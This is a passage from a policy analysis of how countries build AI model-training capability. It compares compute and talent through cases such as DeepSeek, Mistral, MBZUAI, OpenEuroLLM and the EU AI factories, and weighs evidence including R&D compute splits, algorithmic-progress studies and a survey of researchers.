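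The difficulties are pace and scale. One of the longer test runs takes about 5 × 10²² operations, so the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 would cover nearly 70 of them. DeepSeek trained its first 67-billion-parameter model within five months of registering as a company, whereas OpenEuroLLM's largest new models after a year had 2 billion parameters. By March 2026, OpenEuroLLM had secured time on four major EuroHPC machines for the rest of the project, but it still needed more. A lab with a single cluster doesn't have to make its software run on several.

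Shared control probably slows the work too, though the consortium's public reports contain no direct evidence of this. Its twenty partners have their own languages and research interests, so they have good reasons to want different models. OpenEuroLLM can't narrow its goals as easily as DeepSeek, which could ignore video generation, because it has to keep languages such as Estonian even if dropping them would improve its mathematics score.

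### Whether the skill decays

Stasenko and Langlais would probably see the end of BigScience as typical of what goes wrong in Europe. They think a team starts losing its skill as soon as it stops building models, and that buying more chips will not restore it. If they are right, funding a model as a project with a final report is close to useless, because the team's skill is the most valuable product and it disappears when the grant ends. However, their lab, Pleias, would benefit from permanent funding, and their experience is mostly with small models. Pleias's first family ranged from 350 million to 3 billion parameters (Willison, 2024, *New Pleias 1.0 LLMs trained exclusively on openly licensed data*).

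A research group's know-how can decay in at least three ways, and the evidence for them varies. People may forget what they learned, though this seems slow, since a Hugging Face engineer solved a problem in SmolLM3 by remembering a bug from years before. People may also leave, which can be much faster, as happened with the first Llama team. Finally, other labs keep improving while a team is idle. If leading labs' compute multiplier triples every year, a plausible round number, a team that stops for 18 months falls behind by a factor of 3¹·⁵, or about 5, even if nobody leaves or forgets anything.

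DeepSeek's record suggests that recipes last fairly well. The mixture-of-experts design it published in January 2024 was still central to its best model in 2026. A team that returned after two years away could reuse a good deal, but it would have missed reinforcement learning for reasoning, training on agents' records and several new forms of attention. Researchers who had kept working would also know which published ideas had failed in their own tests.

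Meta's recovery in less than a year contradicts the strongest form of the claim, but it depended more on pay than on compute, and few governments could match those salaries. For most countries, keeping a team is much cheaper than rebuilding one. Thirty engineers at an assumed €300,000 a year each would cost €18 million over two years, less than 0.1% of the €20 billion planned for Europe's AI gigafactories. They would also need chips to run experiments and stay in practice.

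Using other people's open models doesn't maintain the skill of training one. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), a policy paper, argues that access to a model does not by itself bring the knowledge gained by building one, or the ability to replace it. It recommends public spending on expertise, leadership and lasting institutions, and an exit plan for anyone who adopts an open model that others developed in private. The argument is sensible, but like Pleias's it rests on judgement, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly a training team loses its skill.

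### Culture, leadership, money and luck

DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that its culture was the cause, however attractive that culture is and however well Liang describes it. People study DeepSeek because it succeeded. Other labs may have hired clever graduates, set no targets and produced nothing memorable, but there are no leaked transcripts of their investor meetings to study. Freedom is also not enough by itself. Meta's basic research lab gave its scientists a great deal of it and produced the first Llama, but Llama 4 was still a disappointment.

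Hugging Face is perhaps the best example of good research habits without much money. Its careful work on SmolLM3, including a decision to restart training, produced one of the best 3-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek used a similar approach and at least 16 times the pretraining compute to make a model that worried Silicon Valley. Such habits seem to determine how much a group gets from its compute, but the amount of compute still limits what it can achieve. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attributes the gap with American labs to compute rather than talent.

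Leadership is harder to separate from culture. Liang Wenfeng reads the technical details, controls DeepSeek and paid for it from his own fund, so he could wait for results and settle arguments quickly. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta, but Llama 4 failed. The difference may be how closely each leader was involved in the experiments, but two cases are too few to establish that. A consortium has no one with such control, and a ministry that funds one rarely wants to let a single researcher drop a partner's favourite project.

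DeepSeek was also lucky in its timing. High-Flyer bought its 10,000 A100s before the restrictions and before ChatGPT made such chips scarce, largely for reasons of its own. Those chips let young researchers make low-stakes mistakes in 2023, when the frontier was closer and a training run of less than 10²⁴ operations could still produce a respectable model. A national lab that adopted all of DeepSeek's habits today would face much larger rivals and have to get its first 10,000 chips in a far more expensive market.

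## Where experienced model trainers come from

People learn to run a training job on 4,000 chips by working in labs that have the chips and can tolerate their mistakes, as DeepSeek's recruits did in 2023. No university offers a degree in this work, and few such labs exist. A government can try to build one at home, hire people who have worked in one abroad, or open an office where those people already live. Sometimes it benefits by luck, when a few experienced trainers leave a foreign company's local branch to start their own firm.

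The times in this table come mostly from single cases, and all of them assume that the chips are available from the first day.

| Route | Time to a first serious model | Main cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local graduates who practise in a domestic lab | 5 months to a first model, 17 to a strong one (DeepSeek) | Chips for experiments that go wrong | No local lab can employ them, so they emigrate |
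| Returnees | Probably under a year once they agree to come | Pay close to foreign offers | They bring publications but no experience of large runs |
| Hiring from abroad | About 9 months (Meta's rebuilt team) | Up to $15 million or so for a well-known researcher | They leave again and take their knowledge with them |
| Offices abroad | 7 months, around an existing core (MBZUAI) | Californian or Parisian salaries | The skill never reaches the country that pays for it |
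| Founders who leave a foreign lab's branch | 5 months, after years in the branch (Mistral) | Private capital; the foreign lab has paid for the training | No government can make it happen |
| Practice on a public cluster | About 8 months (Apertus) | Chip time worth some $18 million at $3 an hour, plus staff | The allocation is too small, or the team breaks up afterwards |

### DeepSeek's authors

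The most detailed data on the origins of a successful team concern DeepSeek. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of publications, for the 223 names on the company's first five research papers. They found profiles for 211 people and institutional affiliations for 201, some going back to 1989, and traced each person's moves between countries. In June 2026, they extended the analysis to seven papers in an update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

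| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

In the 2025 data, 31 of the 49 authors with American experience had spent just one year in the United States. Nine had stayed for five years or more, and only three of them still had an American affiliation. According to the update, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and a longer stay in the United States did not make people more likely to remain there.

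Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now produce world-class AI researchers without foreign help, and that chip export controls alone cannot protect an American lead. The data fit these conclusions, but the support is weaker than it looks from the percentages.

The 70.3% is the figure most likely to mislead, because it looks like a return rate. A return rate would have to count everyone who left, but this sample includes only people who wrote a paper for a company in Hangzhou, so it omits nearly all the Chinese researchers who went abroad and stayed. It is more surprising that almost 30% of the mobile authors did not end up in China, though some of these may be cases where different people with the same name were counted as one.

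The data contain several signs of such mix-ups. The list of American institutions includes a children's hospital in Boston, a cancer centre in Houston and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. Four DeepSeek authors appear never to have studied or worked in China. Liang Wenfeng, who has spent his career running a fund and an AI company in Hangzhou, is recorded as having moved back and forth between China and the United States. The average author has 61 publications, a lot for a company that mainly hires new graduates. Merging several people into one profile adds foreign affiliations and citations, so the true share of authors who never left China may well be higher than 55%. Other errors inflate that share, since a publication catalogue misses internships and company jobs abroad that led to no paper.

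The update gives another reason for caution. It again finds a core of 31 people, this time on all seven papers. They should be the same people as before, since anyone on all seven was also on the first five. In 2025, 14 of the 28 with known affiliations had been only at Chinese institutions, but a year later the figure was ten of 31. Four of them may have gone abroad in the meantime, though changes in the catalogue seem a more likely explanation.

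Even perfect records would reveal little about who can train a model. Of the 197 people credited on the V3 paper, 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance, while two had mixed roles. Citations also do not measure the ability to trace a loss spike or a slow disk. Zegart and Johnston use them to argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had assumed, since the median author had 249 citations, not far below the 338 for the people behind OpenAI's o1 model. But they collected the data in February 2025, when other researchers were already citing DeepSeek's own papers. Citations of those papers also contributed to the median's rise to 681 a year later, as the update acknowledges.

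The evidence on DeepSeek's staff also lacks a comparison group. Other Chinese labs recruited from Peking University, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and some of those labs trained unremarkable models. If their staff had similar careers, a domestic education cannot explain why DeepSeek did better.

The studies show that a team can reach DeepSeek's level with many people who never worked in an American lab. These people learned the practical part of the job at DeepSeek, on chips that High-Flyer had bought for other reasons. A training run needs perhaps two or three dozen people, so even a small country with good universities can probably find enough graduates. It is less likely to have an employer who will let them spend two years learning on thousands of chips.

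### France and the foreign branch

France got its model trainers largely from two American companies. Meta opened a research lab in Paris in 2015, and Google's DeepMind later opened one there. In the spring of 2023, Arthur Mensch left DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta to found Mistral. Lample and Lacroix were among the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper, so they had just taken part in the kind of work their new company needed. Mistral released its first model that September.

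Five months is very fast, but the preparation arguably began in 2015, when Meta started paying researchers in Paris and giving them access to its clusters. Meta did this for eight years, and France benefited at almost no cost. Other governments can encourage foreign labs to open local branches and make it easy for staff to leave and start companies, but they cannot control when anyone does so.

Mistral then had to build a large organisation around a few veterans, people who had seen at least one large run through from start to finish. Lample's science team grew from three researchers to about 300, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The greatest advantage of a founding core is probably that each veteran can teach several newcomers during a real run, and some of those newcomers can lead the next one.

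In October 2026 Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. The company trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, and Franzen reports that training took about two months. Assuming 30% utilisation, the chips performed about 1.3 × 10²⁵ useful operations, somewhat more than DeepSeek needed to pretrain V4-Pro. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, the cluster would have cost $114 million.

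The result is a strong open-weight model. Mistral reports that Large 4 solved 61.7% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects. Its launch chart lists the Chinese model GLM-5.3 at 61%, an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 57% and Reflection's Beam at 44%. Franzen warns that these scores depend heavily on the software around each model, and that the test's public leaderboard shows different results. In a blind comparison that Mistral commissioned, professional programmers rated Large 4's code 3.74 out of 5, ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 3.59 but well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 4.22. Mistral published the weights at the end of October.

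Independent results confirm that Mistral's models have improved a lot. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* reports that Large 4 scores 26 on version 5.0.2 of the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, while the earlier Medium 3.5 scores 5. The complaint by Pleias's Stasenko and Langlais in June 2026 that Mistral was falling further behind was therefore fair at the time, but Mistral has since closed much of the gap with other open-weight developers.

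It is harder to say what changed, since Mistral had its veterans from the beginning and still lagged. It trained its previous flagship, Large 3, on 3,000 older Nvidia H200 chips. The new cluster has about a quarter more chips, each more than twice as fast, so its peak speed is nearly three times as high. The research team also grew and gained practice, and the company put more work into reinforcement learning. Lample expects further gains as Mistral expands its training capacity, which suggests that people are no longer its main constraint. Yet in a policy paper addressed to the EU, Mistral lists attracting and keeping talent first among its proposals and asks for a fast track for hiring. However, a company with 300 researchers would benefit from cheaper and easier recruitment even if recruitment were not its main constraint.

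### The Emirates and the office abroad

The United Arab Emirates began with few local specialists and a lot of money. Its Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research body in Abu Dhabi, recruited internationally and in September 2023 released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open models. Training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. About 15 months later, DeepSeek released V3, a far better model trained with slightly less compute. A wealthy state can evidently hire enough people to complete a very large training run within a few years, but that does not give it training methods as good as its hardware.

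TII has since turned to small models. Its Falcon H1R, released in January 2026, has 7 billion parameters and scored 88.1% on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R*. That score is impressive for a model of this size, but training one gives developers little practice in running thousands of chips.

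The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, instead put its labs where the researchers were. In May 2025, it set up an Institute of Foundation Models with a new lab in Sunnyvale, California, alongside sites in Paris and Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI, 2025). It said it wanted access to California's researchers and companies, and an engineer at Google or Meta could join the Sunnyvale lab without moving house.

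Seven months later, the institute released K2-V2, a model trained from scratch. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and came close to the larger Qwen3-235B. The institute began with some experience, because people around the university had already trained an earlier K2 model on the cluster with four spare servers mentioned above. In September 2026, MBZUAI (2026) released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters, along with the weights, code, training data and methods.

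The flagship scores 31 on the Intelligence Index, against a median of 18 for open-weight models of similar size, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. Mistral's 26 may come from a different version of the index, so the two scores do not show which model is better. The 32-billion-parameter model looks weaker. MBZUAI calls it one of the most capable dense models for local use, but an early version scores 36.6 on a test of work in a computer terminal, while Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-27B scores 79.8, according to the developers' own comparison in Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*. The gap is much narrower on graduate-level science questions, where the scores are 82.3 and 90.5. The model can evidently answer difficult questions, and lags mainly in the long practical tasks that depend on reinforcement learning and good practice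 environments.

By these measures, the Emirates have a competent model trained from scratch and something close to a strong open-weight one. It is less clear whether they have the skill. An engineer in Sunnyvale can leave for a richer lab nearby, and the American government, which barred foreigners from using two Claude models in June 2026, could also restrict what a Californian lab may send to Abu Dhabi. Publishing everything is a partial defence, because nobody can take back public code and data, but the people who remember why the code was written that way would still be in California.

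The obvious remedy is to rotate staff, so that people from Abu Dhabi work beside the veterans on every run and a later run takes place mostly at home. MBZUAI is a university, so it has students to send. Without an arrangement like this, a foreign office resembles a long contract with a supplier. It may be good value, but it doesn't give the country a capability of its own.

### Britain and its large neighbour

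Britain has the opposite problem, because it has a frontier lab but does not own it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google DeepMind is still based in London. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Neon, came out in November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it slightly more capable than Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at about 17% less cost per task. No British-owned developer has a general model close to it. If a British frontier model must be one that no foreign power can switch off, Gemini does not qualify, regardless of how many of its developers work in London.

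A new British effort would need a core of experienced model trainers. London probably has more of them than any other city in Europe, and DeepMind trained many of them. But DeepMind also makes them hard to hire, because it can offer Google's chips, American-style pay in shares, and colleagues who work on the same problems. A public lab that offers less on all three will mostly attract people whom DeepMind did not want or who strongly prefer public work. A long notice period or a non-compete clause can add months before they start.

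Some of DeepMind's veterans do leave, but often for other countries, so Britain has had to share the benefits of their training. Mensch went from its Paris office to Mistral. Ioannis Antonoglou, one of its early engineers, co-founded Reflection, the American company that trained Beam. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started his next AI company in California.

The evidence for crowding out is weaker. It could explain why Britain lacks an independent lab, but so could a shortage of investors willing to put billions into a British rival. France is a partial counterexample, since Mistral was founded there even though Meta and Google also competed for researchers in Paris. Researchers may find a branch office easier to leave than a headquarters because the important decisions and the most interesting jobs are at headquarters, but with only one case on each side, this is only a guess.

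The two explanations call for different policies. If DeepMind's offers are the obstacle, a new lab has to match them for perhaps five or ten people, and should give those people control of the research. If capital is the obstacle, veterans will leave without encouragement once someone is willing to fund them. Britain's £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh does not directly address either problem, though it could be part of an offer to a returning team.

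### What a core team costs

Reliable data on pay are scarce, because these people are few and negotiate in private. The public hears about the top of the market, such as the packages of about $15 million that large companies reportedly offered some of DeepSeek's main researchers. One such package would buy 500 chips at the assumed price of $30,000 each.

Suppose a national lab pays five veterans $15 million each and 25 other engineers €300,000 a year each. The veterans cost $75 million, roughly the price of 2,500 chips, and the other engineers cost €7.5 million a year. Paying all 30 people the top price would cost $450 million, about a fifth of the $2.1 billion in chips that the hypothetical lab would have needed to match the effect of better engineering and a better recipe. Judged by cost alone, a core team is good value for any country seriously considering a large cluster.

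Public institutions can rarely decide on cost alone. A ministry that pays an engineer 50 times its permanent secretary's salary will have to explain this in parliament, which is one reason companies and Gulf states find it easier to recruit with very high pay than European universities do. South Korea has tried a compromise, subsidising its national competitors' recruitment from abroad. Not everyone wants the highest offer, which may also help. Returnees often have family reasons to come home, and some researchers prefer to work openly, which the leading American labs no longer allow to the same degree.

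The usual mistake is to hire one famous researcher, who may have designed an architecture without ever having seen a cluster fail. Even an experienced model trainer needs colleagues who know the network, the storage and the data. Five people who have worked together before would be worth more than five strangers with better citation records. Meta's recovery after Llama 4 is the best available example of buying a team quickly, and no government has shown that it can do the same.

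### Learning on public machines

Countries that cannot afford to hire experienced model trainers can let their own engineers practise on existing public supercomputers. The EU has spent about €10 billion on its "AI factories", public supercomputing centres with support for AI users. Interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025) examined the original thirteen centres and concluded that they suit research and mid-sized models but cannot match the private clusters used for large commercial models. Jupiter, in Germany, has 24,000 of the same Nvidia GH200 chips that the Swiss team used to train Apertus. At full capacity, it could supply that run's roughly six million chip-hours in a little over ten days.

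No single team gets all of Jupiter, though. Researchers, start-ups and small firms can use the factories free of charge. A "fast lane" application takes four working days and provides up to 50,000 chip-hours over three months, the equivalent of 23 chips running around the clock. That is less than half of what Hugging Face used on ablations for the small SmolLM3. A team that used its whole allowance for one rehearsal on 1,024 chips could run it for two days, which is too short to find a fault that appears only after weeks of full load.

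People can therefore use the fast lane to learn how to run ablations, prepare data and fine-tune models, but not how to keep a large job running. For that, they need the large-scale allocations, which last up to a year and have no fixed upper limit. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, used the public machines LUMI and Jupiter to train TildeOpen, a model with more than 30 billion parameters. Latvia has fewer than two million people, so a small country can evidently get access.

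Location may matter more than the EU's plans allow for. *The Talent Domain*, from the think tank Interface, calculated that ten of the thirteen sites were too far from existing concentrations of AI specialists, and warned that the centres could stand partly empty or train people who then build their careers elsewhere. Remote access solves much of the first problem, since an engineer in Paris can run a job in Finland, but it does not prevent emigration. Richer labs want to hire engineers who have just spent a year training a 70-billion-parameter model on a public cluster.

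A government can reduce that loss by funding the next run before the current one ends, though public research grants usually fund it only afterward.

### Whether people follow the chips

Advocates of compute could object to much of this evidence by arguing that good researchers go where the chips are because they want to run experiments. If so, talent shortages result from hardware shortages, and a government should buy the hardware and wait for researchers to come.

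An experienced engineer will probably not join a lab whose machine is due in three years, whatever the salary. High-Flyer had its 10,000 A100s two years before it started DeepSeek, and Chi Yu remembered the amount of compute per person as one of the attractions. The Franco-German Frontier AI Initiative stalled partly because it had no compute to offer the researchers it wanted.

Access to chips alone does not attract or retain researchers. Meta has lost 11 of the 14 people named on the first Llama paper. Two of them, Lample and Lacroix, left one of the world's largest clusters for a company that owned none, presumably because they wanted control over the work and a share of the proceeds. The Emirates may import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, but still opened a lab in Sunnyvale, California, rather than relying on hardware to draw researchers to Abu Dhabi.

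The objection is most convincing when it is about compute per researcher rather than the size of a country's data centres. Liang put DeepSeek's fleet at the equivalent of about 20,000 H-class chips in 2026, and V4's report lists about 270 researchers and engineers, or about 74 chips each. Mistral's 3,800 training chips work out to about 13 for each of its 300 researchers, though these chips are much faster and the company has others. A team of 30 that relied on one fast-lane allocation would have less than one chip per person.

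A national lab with 30 people would need about 2,200 chips, worth some $67 million, to match DeepSeek's ratio of chips to people. That sum is about 0.3% of the €20 billion planned for Europe's gigafactories. So even if researchers do go where the chips are, a country can attract a capable small team by reserving a cluster for them, and most of the €20 billion needs some other justification.

This works for a competent model and perhaps for a strong open-weight one. But researchers who want to work at the frontier will compare the offer with labs that can use tens of thousands of chips in a single training run, as Meta did for Behemoth, and 2,200 chips will not impress them. At the frontier, the advocates of compute are probably right that a lab needs the hardware before it can recruit the people.

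## What still requires more compute

Good researchers ask how many chips they will get because they learn by running experiments. If most know-how comes from experiments that need a large cluster, a country may lack experienced people because it lacks the machines they would learn on. This is the best argument for buying hardware first.

### How labs divide their compute

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about ten times as much on computing for research and development in 2024 as on the training runs that produced its released models. Press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research spending for 2024 to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion.

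It then estimated the cost of each final run. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. These ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, so the estimate is rough.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The last row of the table adds Hugging Face's SmolLM3, with compute priced at $3 per chip-hour.

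| Developer | Period | Final runs | Other R&D computing | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $480 million | $4.5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $27 million | $189 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Oct. 2024 – Sept. 2025 | $32 million | $109 million | 22.6% |
| Hugging Face (SmolLM3 pretraining) | 2025 | $0.8 million | $0.5 million | 63% |

Not all the "other" computing produces know-how. Some of it makes synthetic data, and some trains models that are never released. Chips also sit idle more often during research than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the money spent. The share MiniMax spent on final runs would fall to about 12% without its video model Hailuo, whose cost is especially uncertain. Even so, all three companies spent most of their R&D computing budgets on work other than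 final runs, although OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times as large as either of the others.

A follower should need fewer experiments, since it can read papers, study its rivals' models and avoid ideas that have failed elsewhere. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu sensibly draw no firm conclusion from three cases. SmolLM3 fits the prediction best. Hugging Face was improving on a model it had already trained, mostly with known methods, and it spent less on tests and repairs than on the training run itself.

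The split between final training runs and other work affects how many chips a government should order. If a lab that works like OpenAI got only enough compute for its final runs, it would have about a tenth of what it needs, while a lab that works like Hugging Face would have almost two thirds.

### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Some experiments have to be large because small ones would miss the improvement being tested. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), while checking an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

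The researchers, most of them at MIT, took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each older version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes at once was only 7.9, because improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for methods the group had not tested raised the total to about 76, which still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

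The group then trained two families of models at a range of sizes. One used the LSTM, a leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory. The other used the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which can look directly at every earlier token. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

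The two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a × C^(−α) for the old design and b × C^(−β) for the new one, where C is compute and β is larger than α. The new design's compute multiplier is then

multiplier = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where C is the compute the old design would need and k is a constant. The multiplier therefore keeps growing as budgets grow. The group's figures imply that it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

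Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical large budget in 2023, and attributed a 352-fold improvement to the Transformer. The corrected split between model size and training text contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a combined improvement of about 3,360-fold. At 10¹⁶ operations, total progress might have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

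This is a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in these scaling tests had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take about 10¹⁷ operations, so the group extended its curves roughly 130,000-fold. Meta extended its curves 3,800-fold for Llama 3, and even over that range a difference in the third decimal place of an exponent mattered. Poor tuning may also have hurt the LSTMs' results, since few people have tried to scale them up. The group ran no experiments on data selection or mixtures of experts, and it did not cover methods introduced after 2023.

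Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain more from new methods than small ones. This is true of the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, but no national lab would train an LSTM today, and the switch does not widen the gap between two labs that both use Transformers. The later changes to the Transformer that the group tested gave about the same gain at every size, so small labs can benefit from them too. Some methods even favour small budgets, as Mohri and colleagues found for data filtering.

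Small labs have a harder time discovering such methods. Suppose a new design has a multiplier of 0.9 in a small test, slightly worse than the old one, but the multiplier rises by 12% with each tenfold increase in compute. At 100,000 times the compute, it would reach about 1.6. A group that can only test small models would have dropped the idea after the first experiment. Reliance on small models also partly explains why the early scaling law wrongly favoured oversized models.

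A lab behind the frontier can wait for someone else to run the large test and publish the result, which is how most developers got the Transformer. This may be enough to build a strong open-weight model as long as DeepSeek and others keep publishing their methods. It will not get a lab to the frontier, because the leading American companies keep much of what they learn secret.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

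China's leading labs have strong staff but too few chips, so they are a good test of how much chips matter on their own. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that "talent is not the bottleneck; resources are the biggest bottleneck," according to Tencent Tech's transcript. In his view, Chinese researchers are somewhat behind American ones only because less compute gives them fewer chances to experiment. He said that companies can train new people quickly and that even $100 million pay packages are small compared with what American labs spend on computing. He also said that DeepSeek had set the size of its model by working out what its chips could train.

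Liang estimated that China was one to two years behind the United States, with a twentieth of the compute. He also gave shorter estimates, and *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) summarises his range as six to 18 months.

A shortage of chips could produce a lag of that length by itself. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If recipes also improve threefold a year, the round figure assumed earlier, effective compute at the frontier grows about 12-fold a year. A lab with an equally good recipe but a twentieth of the chips would then be

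log 20 ÷ log 12.3 ≈ 1.2 years

behind. The actual lag may be shorter. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has helped build several open models, visited Chinese labs in April 2026. In an interview for Huxiu's *美国AI研究员的中国之旅* (2026), he put their lag at six to nine months on standard tests, though he thought the American lead was larger in real use. On these figures, the gap does not require any shortage of talent, and Chinese labs may even be making up some of it through efficiency, distillation or ideas borrowed from the leaders.

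Liang had an interest in blaming chips because DeepSeek was raising money to expand, partly by adding computing capacity (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). The explanation also flatters his staff. DeepSeek did not officially confirm the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). Huxiu warned that speech-recognition software had produced its published version without separating the speakers, and that names and numbers might be wrong.

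There are also reasons to believe him. He was speaking privately, and Fan and Li's sources said his frustration over the leak was partly why he suspended a second funding round. He warned the same investors that DeepSeek would have trouble spending their money because chips were scarce and expensive. If it managed to spend 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in 2026, he said, the purchasing department would have done superbly. He had already named the ban on advanced chips, rather than money, as DeepSeek's problem in a 2024 interview. At that time, ChinaTalk noted in introducing its translation, High-Flyer paid for everything and DeepSeek had no plans to raise funds.

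His figure for DeepSeek's own chips is more doubtful. He put it at the equivalent of about 20,000 H-class chips, but in 2024 ChinaTalk quoted an outside guess of more than 50,000. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he also said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest chips, and that DeepSeek needed them less than its competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Some restricted chips evidently still get through, though fewer than he wants.

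Liang seemed to contradict himself at another point in the meeting, when he said that resources were not a problem and that only the stability of his team was beyond compromise. The two statements are compatible if a shortage of chips delays DeepSeek but losing its team would stop it. He said that any other setback would delay the company by at most six months or a year. DeepSeek already has its team, so more chips would probably improve its models most, even though the team matters more to its survival.

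Other people in Chinese labs make similar complaints. Huxiu's *美国投资人走进中国AI* (2026) summarises the field notes of David Cheng, an investor at DCM, which is active in the United States and China. Cheng heard an estimate that the United States has more than ten times the effective compute of all Chinese labs combined. A senior researcher at a leading lab told him that the lab had improved its post-training out of necessity, because it could not get high-performance chips. Labs can't spare the compute for exploratory pretraining runs that might fail, so they also miss the ones that would have worked. Lambert found the same anxiety among the teams he met. Most relied on Nvidia chips for training and could use Huawei's only for running finished models, which left them little room to try new architectures.

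But Lambert also attributes the American lead to a mature industry that supplies expert training data, and to what closed developers learn from their users. More chips would not directly provide either. Chinese AI companies also have less money, about a tenth of the funds available to American ones, according to Yap (2026) in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*.

All this evidence concerns the step from a strong open-weight model to the frontier. DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals had already built strong models when they complained of a chip shortage, and export controls make their shortage unusually severe. A European lab with enough money can buy Nvidia's latest chips, as Mistral has done. A country without a team like DeepSeek's cannot assume that a lack of chips is what holds it back.

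### A survey of AI researchers

The best-known evidence that talent matters more than compute comes from a survey of American AI researchers that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) conducted in the spring and summer of 2022. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the AI conference AAAI, describes the sample and results.

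The team collected the email addresses of 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and of 3,894 people in industry jobs. The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, which together amount to less than 2% of the addresses. Two thirds of those who finished worked at universities and 29% in industry.

Each respondent chose the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field, and rated what had made it succeed. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If a project's budget doubled, about half said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents had abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers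 than for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute.

The heaviest users of compute worried more than other respondents about having enough in future. They were also more likely to make compute their first budget priority, according to CSET's report.

Gelles and colleagues merged their two highest categories of use, 50,000 to 500,000 chip-hours and above 500,000, because so few respondents fell into either. The main training run for SmolLM3, a small model, would be in the merged category, and Apertus took about six million chip-hours. The survey therefore covered few people, if any, who had trained a model on the scale that governments now have in mind.

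The questions were also a poor test of which input is the binding constraint. Almost any researcher would call skill important to their best project, whether or not skilled people were scarce. The question about doubling the budget was a better test, but twice the budget of a typical university project might pay for another researcher or a few chips, not a cluster. Researchers also choose projects to suit the machines they have. One respondent avoided work that needed more compute and saw "several lifetimes worth of projects" in the remaining areas.

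The survey also ended months before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents expected compute to drive less of the next decade's progress than of the last. While 59% strongly agreed that it had driven progress over the past decade, 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next. But OpenAI has since sharply increased its spending on compute. It spent roughly $7 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI puts its commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion.

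Gelles and colleagues accept that a shortage of compute holds back work on large foundation models, but they say this concerns a small minority of researchers. Their survey is better evidence about a country's ordinary AI research than about its frontier training. A ministry that gives chips to every university may find that only the groups already using many chips have the staff and projects to use more.

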